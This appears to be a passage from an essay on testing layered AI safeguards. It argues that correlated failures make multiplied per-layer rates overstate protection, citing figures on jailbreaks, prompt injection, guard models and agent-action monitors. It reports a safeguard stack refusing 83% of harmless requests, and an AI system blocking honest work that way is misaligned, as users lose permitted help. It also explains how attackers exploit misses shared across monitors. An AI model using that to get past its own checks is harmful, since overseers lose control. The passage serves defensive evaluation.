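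Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that testers cannot measure ρ by attacking each safeguard separately and noting which harmful requests get through. An adaptive attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard, and a prompt that gets past one may be stopped by another. The layers in a working system also run in sequence, and each may alter the text that the next one sees. So the overlap in requests that get through separately attacked safeguards, the rate at which the safeguards miss the same prompt, and the success of an attack on the whole stack are three different quantities, and none can be calculated from the others.

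In their experiments, differences in request difficulty explained much of the shared failure, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. Excluding pairs with the guard model, a separate network trained to recognize harmful text, correcting for difficulty removed 71% of the association between safeguards. In every comparison precise enough to tell, estimates based on testing safeguards individually overstated the full stack's effectiveness.

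The number of layers was also a poor guide to their strength, because in practice the defense relied on one of the seven, the guard model. It cut the main attack's success from 74% to 3%, while another safeguard cut it only to 65% and the other five made no clear difference. The guard model was weaker against a second kind of attack, which got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the budget.

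McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that a standard attack had a 0% success rate against a layered safeguard, while an attack designed for layers succeeded 71% of the time against the same safeguard.

Layers can even weaken each other. In Anthropic's coding tests, a classifier for detecting cybersecurity misuse passed many of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The older model wrote 95% of the valid responses, and prompt injections succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it served. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests were not a random sample, so Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the rest, but the classifier still exposed users to prompt injection by passing requests to the older model. The figure for Fable 5 rose from 0.41%, which Digital Applied reported from an earlier card, to 9.70% in the September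 card, probably in part because the September card was the first to count such substitutions in all these tests.

### What correlated layers are still worth

Correlation reduces the gain from a second layer, but the layer still helps if it stops any attack that the first misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed write this gain as p₁ multiplied by the chance that the second layer catches an attack the first has missed. The 54-fold improvement in Knight and Leveson's experiment was large, though far smaller than multiplying the probabilities would predict.

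Layers also force attackers to make more attempts. Anthropic tested its models with and without probes, an extra safeguard that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Against Gray Swan's stronger attacker, the probes reduced the share of attempts that breached Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. With 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded in almost every scenario (36, compared with 38 without probes). VentureBeat reports a similar result for the older Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

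A layer that only slows an attacker down becomes valuable when it is combined with monitoring and a quick response. Suppose each try succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure carries a 5% chance that the company notices and closes the account. With unlimited tries the attacker would eventually succeed, but his chance of succeeding before the account is closed is only about 17%. Adding a layer that halves his success rate per try lowers that chance to about 9%. Such a layer helps less against prompt injection, because attackers can practice in private.

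Adding layers can also block more honest users, because any one layer can refuse a request. In one test, Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83% of the harmless requests, whereas measurements of the individual safeguards had suggested 60%.

### When multiplying is justified

Multiplying probabilities is best justified when a known random process makes the events independent. If a bank's computer draws two four-digit codes separately and at random, a thief who knows neither has one chance in 100 million of guessing both on the first try. No experiment is needed to show that the codes are independent, because that follows from how the computer chose them. Safeguards trained on similar data and facing the same attacks have no such process behind them, so their independence has to be measured.

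In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) collected 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, and recorded which of them each safeguard failed to stop. Some safeguards were language models acting as judges, and another was a list of 174 rules that match patterns in the text.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed separately | Predicted joint misses | Measured joint misses |
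|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Together, the two judges missed half as many actions as either did alone, but nearly five times as many as multiplying their miss rates predicts. The rules and the judge came very close to the prediction, probably because matching patterns and reading for meaning tend to fail on different actions. Yang still doesn't call them independent. The measured 1.3% represents only seven actions, so the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

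A layer's own score did not predict how much it would add to the other layers. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule list's miss rate by a fifth, but it caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through. A layer can also be close to independent of the others and still be too weak to help much. The rules missed 53% of a separate set of actions from areas that the standard rules did not cover.

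Confirming a very small joint miss rate takes a very large test. To show with 95% confidence that two filters together miss less than 0.01% of attacks, a tester needs about 30,000 representative attacks with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments can't establish independence at the failure rates such systems require, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak.

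Even a test with 30,000 attacks would support the figure only for similar attacks. Nobody in Yang's study adapted to the safeguards, and he warns that his results give no assurance against someone who targets the actions that every layer misses. A claim about such an attacker requires a test on the assembled system, where the attacker knows how it works and has as many tries as in practice. That test measures the joint rate directly, without multiplying the rates for each layer.

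The result can also become outdated without notice. In 50 of the 112 batches of verdicts that Yang collected from one of his judge models, the vendor supplied a different version from the one he had requested. In 36 of those batches, only the record of each call showed the substitution.
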